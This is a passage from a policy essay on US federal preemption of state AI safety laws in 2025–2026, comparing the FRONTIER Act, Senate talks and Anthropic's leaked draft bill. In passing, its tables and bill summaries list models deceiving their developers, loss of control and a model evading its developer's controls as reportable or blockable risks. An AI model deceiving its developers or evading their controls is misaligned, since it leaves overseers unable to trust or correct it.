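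The House passed the package on May 22, 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is a poor measure of support for preemption, since members were voting on a whole budget. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but limits a bill to budget matters. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, so states would have to give up the funds to keep regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians from misuse of AI, then negotiated a five-year version with him that exempted state laws with those aims. She soon abandoned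 the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The margin makes preemption look more unpopular than it was, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. But the vote settled that Congress would not pass a moratorium without concessions in 2025, so supporters of preemption had to offer something in exchange or find another route.

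### What the labs asked for in 2025

OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws before the House bill existed. In March 2025 it responded to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, counting 781 state AI bills that year. It proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security be protected from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 the year before on the ground that frontier safety was a federal matter, but when it could have described the federal duties it wanted, it proposed a voluntary partnership. A careless rival could have joined to escape state law, or stayed out and faced no federal duty.

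Altman made a similar case to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8. He said it was hard to imagine how a company could comply with fifty different sets of rules, and he asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. He also said requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In May 2023 he had told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. His objection to differing state rules can't explain this change, because the agency he proposed in 2023 would also have been national.

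In its own submission to the White House that March, Google asked for a national framework for frontier models that would preempt state laws and focus on national security. It argued that the companies deploying a model are often better placed than its developer to manage the risks. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. But Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, said publicly that a ban on state regulation would hold the field back.

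Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times op-ed on June 5, 2025, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years and nobody could say what would happen in ten. Without a federal plan, he argued, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy to fall back on. He instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to adopt policies for testing them, publish how they planned to test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and disclose before release what they had done to make a model safe.

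Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of this voluntarily. *In 10 years, all bets are off*, a news report on the op-ed, describes Amodei's worry that companies might lose their incentive to stay open as models grew more complex. His position here was consistent with the case for coordinated restraint, because he preferred state laws to no laws at all. Four of the largest technology companies reportedly took the opposite position.

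Amodei's alternative to the moratorium was weaker than his objection to it. He suggested that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws, and that any state laws passed in the meantime should also be limited to transparency. That same month, New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, which banned the release of unreasonably risky models. If Congress had adopted Amodei's standard with broad preemption, a disclosure rule would have displaced a rule that could block a release. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* defends his earlier position by arguing that detailed rules written too soon might have missed the real dangers, and that transparency felt like all that was possible. This explains why Anthropic asked Congress for so little, but not why the states should have been limited to transparency too.

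### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump revived the issue in November 2025, saying that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but could not find the votes. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

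A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main provisions. The attorney general had to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for whatever money a federal broadband program had left for purposes other than building networks. Cruz had tried to get Congress to attach a similar condition six months earlier.

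The order also told two White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. The three-page recommendations called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A speaker in a discussion published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described them as very broad preemption with "very little in the way of federal policy". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to preempt state laws.

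The administration may be able to weaken state laws without winning in court. Colorado's legislature rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Musk's xAI had brought against it. Governor Jared Polis signed the milder replacement, based on giving people notice, on May 14, 2026. xAI's lawsuit shouldn't count heavily against the company under the lobbying test, because Colorado's law was mainly about bias in automated decisions and would not have restrained a race to build dangerous models. But the same pressure could lead a state to weaken a frontier safety law, and neither the order nor the March recommendations would replace that law with binding rules for developers.

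### The Great American AI Act draft

The first serious proposal to trade preemption of state laws for federal rules came on June 4, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would also have imposed federal duties on frontier developers, with the heaviest on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

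The table is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with California's and New York's laws and with SB 315, a bill Illinois legislators had passed in May.

| | State laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Illinois only | Every six months, by federally licensed auditors |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
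| Must harm occur before a report is due? | For most types of incident | No |
| Reports of models deceiving their developers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million in California; $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, repeated daily |
| New state rules on model development | Allowed | Barred for three years |

The audits were the largest improvement. Auditors would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, which is close to what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry in its RSP. California's legislators removed such audits from SB 53. Bullock, who studies AI law, also values that the draft let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety plans. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its practices only superficially. xAI is the kind of careless rival that labs cite in the coordination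 defense, and it meets the disclosure rule without changing much.

Enforcement was the weak point. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate. The government could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. In the earlier example of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer might still have released the model after a damning audit.

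Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption covered more than its safety rules did. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would replace, but also a California law on disclosing training data. Courts might have applied the preemption to still more laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law about how companies offer chatbots to children if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

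Bullock was more worried about laws that did not exist yet. State legislators might have passed much stronger rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models became more dangerous. The draft would have blocked those rules, while Congress, which moves slowly, kept the 2026 version. A sincere lab should therefore compare the federal law with what the states would probably pass over the next three years. Bullock thought that trading only the three existing safety laws for their federal equivalents would be a very reasonable compromise.

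Many groups disliked the draft for opposite reasons. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Two union presidents called it a giveaway to the industry, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has long argued for one national standard in place of state AI laws. When two members of Congress offered one, NetChoice objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This was the draft's strongest provision. A trade group does not speak for every member on every point, but one would expect this objection from companies that want state rules gone more than they want a federal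 rule.

### Anthropic's condition

Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one. Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published the same day, a federal regime would have to "meet or exceed" the framework's strongest measures before Congress preempted any state law. Even then, preemption should cover only functions Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Anthropic also proposed that courts resolve doubts in favor of the states and that compliance with federal law not shield a company from liability under other laws.

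By this standard, the Great American AI Act draft fell short in two ways. It preempted all state laws aimed at model development, whether or not federal law covered the same matter, and it had no clear way to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote that governments should eventually be able to stop or discourage the release of models with significant catastrophic risks, but it listed several options for doing so and said policymakers might begin with a lighter version. A lab could later exploit that vagueness by declaring a fairly weak law strong enough. Amodei is more definite in his essay, writing that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, much as it does with aircraft.

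Anthropic's position changed greatly in a year. In June 2025 Amodei would have let a federal disclosure rule supersede state laws, but in June 2026 his company would have rejected that trade. The new position also carried some risk. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused some military uses of its models, and that relations with the White House had only begun to improve. Trump was pressing Congress for preemption at the time, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the statement "a direct shot" at the White House's policy. A company that wanted only to repair its standing in Washington would have kept quiet about preemption or supported it.

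### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, two days before the House draft and in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* notes. The plan praised the states as "valuable laboratories" and proposed what it called reverse federalism, in which Congress would build a national law from the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

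thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists the duties in the plan. Developers would have to evaluate and reduce severe risks, submit to independent audits, report incidents, secure their models' weights and protect whistleblowers. They would get no blanket exemption from liability. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. He thought that with good details this could be the minimum acceptable deal, and its shape does resemble the narrow trade that Bullock favored.

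In March 2025 OpenAI had offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption, so it had since become willing to concede a good deal more. One explanation is that models had become more dangerous, and another is that preemption had become harder to win. By June 2026 the Senate had rejected a moratorium that required no concessions from the labs, and two states had passed laws that a third was copying, so nobody could expect Congress to override those laws without getting something in return. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) supports the second explanation, describing reverse federalism as a backup plan that Lehane adopted after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation stalled. By then OpenAI was lobbying states to pass laws "that the industry can live with".

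Yet OpenAI also backed the Illinois bill, which required outside audits, as the California and New York laws did not. Nathan Calvin, usually a critic of the company, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company asked for mandatory national rules with evaluation gates before deployment. No state law then required such gates, so a wish to escape state laws can't fully explain the request. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend without limit) that was campaigning for preemption.

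### Where preemption stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that broadly overrides state AI laws. The administration still relies mainly on the executive order, the March recommendations and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement, none of which is a statute. In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now wants to rewrite so that stronger state laws would stay in force. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. It says state laws will probably keep differing, but that a federal standard is possible.

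The federal government has acted even without an AI statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company. A lab that fears arbitrary government power therefore has as much reason to want a federal law as one that fears careless rivals.

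### The patchwork argument

Companies that want preemption usually argue that fifty different sets of rules would be costly and confusing. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article supporting OpenAI's 2025 request, describes a scenario with fifty safety standards, each with its own reporting rules and agency. It adds that California could dictate policy for the whole country. The second complaint weakens the first, because if California's rules become the national standard in practice, companies face one main set of rules, which is nearly as good for coordination as a federal law.

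CCIA, the trade association that also opposed SB 53, puts the gain to the federal budget from overriding state AI laws at roughly $600 billion over the years to 2035, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions about productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

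Those figures cover every kind of AI law, and most of those laws have little to do with the race between frontier developers. Only three states had passed frontier safety laws by the summer of 2026, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest version everywhere. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours to satisfy New York has also met California's usual 15-day deadline. Real conflict would arise only if one state required what another prohibited, or if several states each demanded a separate audit. In July 2026, Lehane himself wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the states were aligning on safeguards. Although the patchwork argument is a good reason to want a national rule for AI in general, it does little to justify removing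 the few rules that bind frontier developers.

A lab that opposes state bills because it considers safety a federal matter should want a binding federal rule, and want it before the state rules disappear. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI instead asked for relief from state laws and offered voluntary cooperation in their place, though it has come much closer to this standard since June 2026. Google asked for a national framework in 2025 while its lobbyists reportedly pressed for a freeze on state laws without one, and the trade group to which it and Meta belong objected to audits when an actual framework appeared. Anthropic also used the patchwork argument, in its comments on the RAISE Act and in Amodei's op-ed, but it did not support removing state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

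Trahan's proposed rewrite would make the labs' motives easier to tell apart. If Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed, every American frontier developer would face a binding rule. That would give a lab worried about careless rivals most of what it says it needs, but it wouldn't solve the problem for a lab worried mainly about complying with fifty different sets of state rules.

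## The federal safety bills of 2026 and Anthropic's own draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a federal safety bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. For most of 2024 and 2025, the labs had been reacting to bills written by legislators, so outsiders had to guess what the labs would have written themselves. A lab that drafts its own bill decides who must prove that a model is dangerous, how strong the proof must be, and what the government may do next. Because Anthropic's draft was confidential, it is closer to the hockey players' secret ballots than a press release would be.

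A lab's draft bill reflects what its lobbyists think Congress might pass as well as what the lab wants. But people who expect to bargain usually start by asking for more than they expect to get, so a lab that wants strong common rules has little reason to propose weak ones, particularly when legislators have already introduced a stronger bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It kept the safety core of their earlier Great American AI Act draft. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

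| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Outside assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate |

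The bill fixes some defects in the state laws. A loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety plans, making it harder for a developer to comply by publishing a superficial plan.

The assessors in the top tier, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. Commerce would license them. An IVO that went easy on a client would risk its business, because Commerce would have to revoke its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it.

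If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's training, release or internal use:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
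2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. By then the Secretary must have replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order before a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

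Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. This is real blocking power, and it extends to training, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act did.

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a dangerous model that became cheap to train might not be covered. The policy newsletter *Policy Gradients* points out in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* that only the very large developers would have their safeguards judged for adequacy. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts the bill's long list of duties with how little it does to build the office that must carry them out. A regulator without staff would struggle to meet the enforceability condition, even if the statute allowed large fines.

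In return, the states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets.

### The Senate talks and the labs' positions

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

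A duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" standard in the final version of SB 1047. It could apply to a developer with poor safeguards before anyone could prove that a disaster was near. Its scope would depend on wording that the senators had not published by mid-September, when they were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted a larger government role in reviewing models.

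In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. It has not passed, and neither has the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, dies, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

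The labs have mostly described the federal law they want in general terms, so their positions on these two bills must partly be inferred. OpenAI wants one national regime, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing because no state can fully match its expertise. Both bills fit that outline, and in September the company asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning.

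Anthropic's general position, stated in June, is that Congress should not preempt state laws without a rigorous federal regime. Its part in the Senate talks is less clear. According to the headline of Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. A lab can hold up a bill because the bill is too weak or too strong, so this report alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker one.

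The evidence on Google is more indirect. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose models the Senate bill would cover. Google asked for federal preemption in 2025, and NetChoice, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, objected to the audits in the draft Great American AI Act. This suggests that Google is more enthusiastic about preemption than about IVOs, though NetChoice's position doesn't bind either company.

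### What Anthropic had proposed in June

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published four months before its draft bill, is an unusually good benchmark for the bill. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

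An outside evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and would publish a review, including any disagreements. Anthropic worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, that the industry pay them through a common fund, and that governments explore licensing them.

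The framework includes several options for blocking powers. In the fullest version, an agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also listed optional protections against abuse, such as requiring the agency to go to court, with temporary orders available in an emergency.

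### The draft bill

Anthropic had to choose among the options in its own framework when it turned the framework into a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the fullest account of Politico's report, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

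Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The labs could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

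The table compares the draft, as Bot Mutiny and Hashim describe it, with the framework and the text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation (one option) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from listed causes |
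| Who can stop it | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A judge, at Commerce's request |
| Weight given to the government's view | Left open | High: a court overturns only arbitrary or unlawful orders | None: the judge decides afresh |
| Evaluators | Must be qualified; licensing to be explored | Licensed for very large developers | Registered and self-certified |
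| Urgent report by the evaluator | Not specified | 72 hours after finding the risk | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
| Power to update standards | Yes, with limits | Yes | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State laws | Preempted only if federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Preempted on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Preempted on the same three, plus a bar on suspending models over catastrophic risk |

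The small difference in the 72-hour rules could matter, for example, if an evaluator found a severe danger in the second week of an eight-week assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline would run from that finding. Under Anthropic's wording, as Politico describes it, the evaluator could lawfully wait until the eight weeks were over and then take three more days.

Some clauses that look bad in Anthropic's draft are also in the FRONTIER Act. Both use the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and both let developers pay their auditors as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Both also give the federal government only one procedure for stopping a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act applies this restriction even to the president. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

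The largest differences between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft concern who must be convinced before a model is restricted, and how. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order that the developer can then contest, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until Commerce wins in court.

### A model that nobody can show to be safe

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is highly skilled in biology, and its tests neither show that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen nor rule it out. Anthropic described a similar problem with its own models when it rewrote its RSP. Suppose also that the evaluator's best guess is a 5% chance that within a year of release someone will use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the threshold in the draft bill. But the evaluator cannot name an attacker or a date, and it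 estimates a 95% chance that no such attack will happen in that time.

Anthropic's draft would probably let the developer release this model. The evaluator might decide that the risk was not imminent, and then no urgent report would be due. If Commerce went to court anyway, it would have to persuade a judge that a 5% chance spread over a year was an imminent risk. It would have only an estimate of that risk to set against the developer's exact figures for the cost of a delay. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on these grounds.

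The FRONTIER Act gives the government a better chance, partly because of its odd definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists now is enough, even if the harm may be a year away. The Secretary could suspend the release on that reading and defend the decision later, although a court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

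Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model even after the IVO found its safeguards inadequate, unless the Secretary acted or the Under Secretary's regulations made the IVO's recommended corrections mandatory. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, and the IVO would then say whether the response was adequate. The bill's list of punishable violations includes failing to respond, but does not clearly cover an inadequate response.

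The strongest version of Anthropic's framework would block the model if the evaluator called the risk significant, even if it was not shown to be imminent. If the evaluator did not know whether the risk was significant, the agency would still have no grounds to act. Under the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's RSP, the developer would instead have to make a strong argument that its model is safe. Amodei's comparison with aircraft also implies that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, since a manufacturer must show that a new plane is airworthy.

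The careless rival in the coordination defense is likely to be in this position. A developer that does little testing produces little evidence of danger, so if the government has to prove imminent harm, that developer gains an advantage over one that looks hard for problems and reports them. Anthropic's draft required outside evaluation, which reduces the advantage, but self-certified evaluators would reduce it less than licensed ones.

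### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also criticized it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

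Anthropic first defended the text through a spokesperson, who told Politico that it represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, published a longer reply. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply and answers it point by point. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the version Anthropic shared with a few of them did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

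A bill that adopts only part of a framework can leave provisions out, but it should not weaken the ones it includes. The framework's fullest option allowed the government to act on a significant risk, but the draft required an imminent one. More importantly, the framework let policymakers begin with a lighter approach to blocking but made preemption conditional on its strongest measures. The draft combined preemption with the lighter approach.

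#### State laws

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the draft's preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. If Anthropic follows through, the revision would answer part of Calvin's complaint that the draft could make it harder than it is today for a court to stop a dangerous model.

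Cimino also wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard should override state safety laws. That is inconsistent with Amodei's June 2025 op-ed, which suggested that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws. Cimino's examples of ordinary preemption, nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, also give the draft little support, because in both fields the federal regulator that took over from the states must approve a plant or product before anyone uses it.

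#### The judge

The most damaging objection concerns the burden of proof. Calvin pointed out that under the draft, the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm that might follow from leaving it available. Mowshowitz argued that some AI failures cannot be undone, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, and he compared it to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, because the export controls that shut down two of its models in June followed what Politico described as a whirlwind series of phone calls between officials and the company's executives. A frontier developer can sincerely support restraint and still want a judge to check an administration that has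 acted this way.

But court approval can be fast or slow. Mowshowitz notes that under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Anthropic's own framework had suggested temporary orders that would expire if a court did not uphold them. The FRONTIER Act also protects developers from arbitrary treatment, with written reasons, deadlines, hearings and later court review. A lab that feared both reckless rivals and reckless officials could have started from that bill and asked for earlier court review. Anthropic instead circulated a draft that protected it well from officials but gave the public much less protection from its rivals.

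Anthropic had the same preference in 2024, when it asked California to limit most pre-harm enforcement to cases of imminent catastrophe, and it still disliked the injunctions that remained in SB 1047. This makes it harder to treat the draft's standard as a mistake made in turning the framework into legal language. Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and he invited further discussion, but he did not promise to lower it.

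#### The thresholds

Cimino defended the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion as coming directly from California law. They do, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and describe, so a high threshold only keeps minor problems out of the paperwork. Anthropic's draft also uses them to determine when the government may stop a model, and its added requirement of imminence makes the test harder to meet. None of the hacks that labs disclosed in the summer of 2026 appears to have caused harm on that scale. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. Those in the FRONTIER Act would need revising too.

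#### Evaluators and future rules

Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators without licenses would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June, but its draft kept only one of the remedies it had suggested then, registration. Cimino suggested that states might set standards for evaluators, but this would help only in states that did so.

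Hashim also objected that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier statements. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that "regulators should have the ability to update rules as needed". A year earlier, it had forecast that prescriptive rules might make sense as early as 2026 or 2027. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing at the nonprofit AVERI, argued that a law that preempts state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can change over time.

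#### Amodei's account

Amodei addressed the draft on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he had not read it. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, with preemption language that was too broad. He said the company's position had not changed. If so, Anthropic would still be committed to the framework, including its mandatory tests and independent evaluations. He also planned to join the lobbying in person, at the state and federal levels.

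If Amodei had not read the draft, it is weaker evidence of what he personally wants but equally strong evidence of what Anthropic asked Congress for, because the company's representatives gave legislators the text and its spokesperson endorsed it. The explanation is also somewhat inconsistent with the earlier ones. In October the spokesperson presented the text as the framework's proposals and Cimino called it a translation, but in December Amodei said the work had gone too far.

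His admission about preemption matters because that clause would have removed existing rules, but it leaves open who must prove that a model is dangerous and who may certify the evaluators. A revised bill could settle both questions. If Anthropic let Commerce act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk, with prompt court review, and supported licensing evaluators, the October draft would look like a badly executed translation. If Anthropic fixed only the language on state laws, Hashim's reading would be hard to reject.

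### OpenAI's proposals, from licensing to testing

The licensing agency that Altman proposed to senators in 2023 would have handled the uncertain biology model well, because a developer that could not show the regulator its model was safe would not get a license to go ahead. By 2025 Altman opposed any requirement for government approval before release.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint falls between these positions. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models under voluntary agreements. The most capable models would have to "undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release". However, CAISI would have no authority to approve or block a release, longform.social reports.

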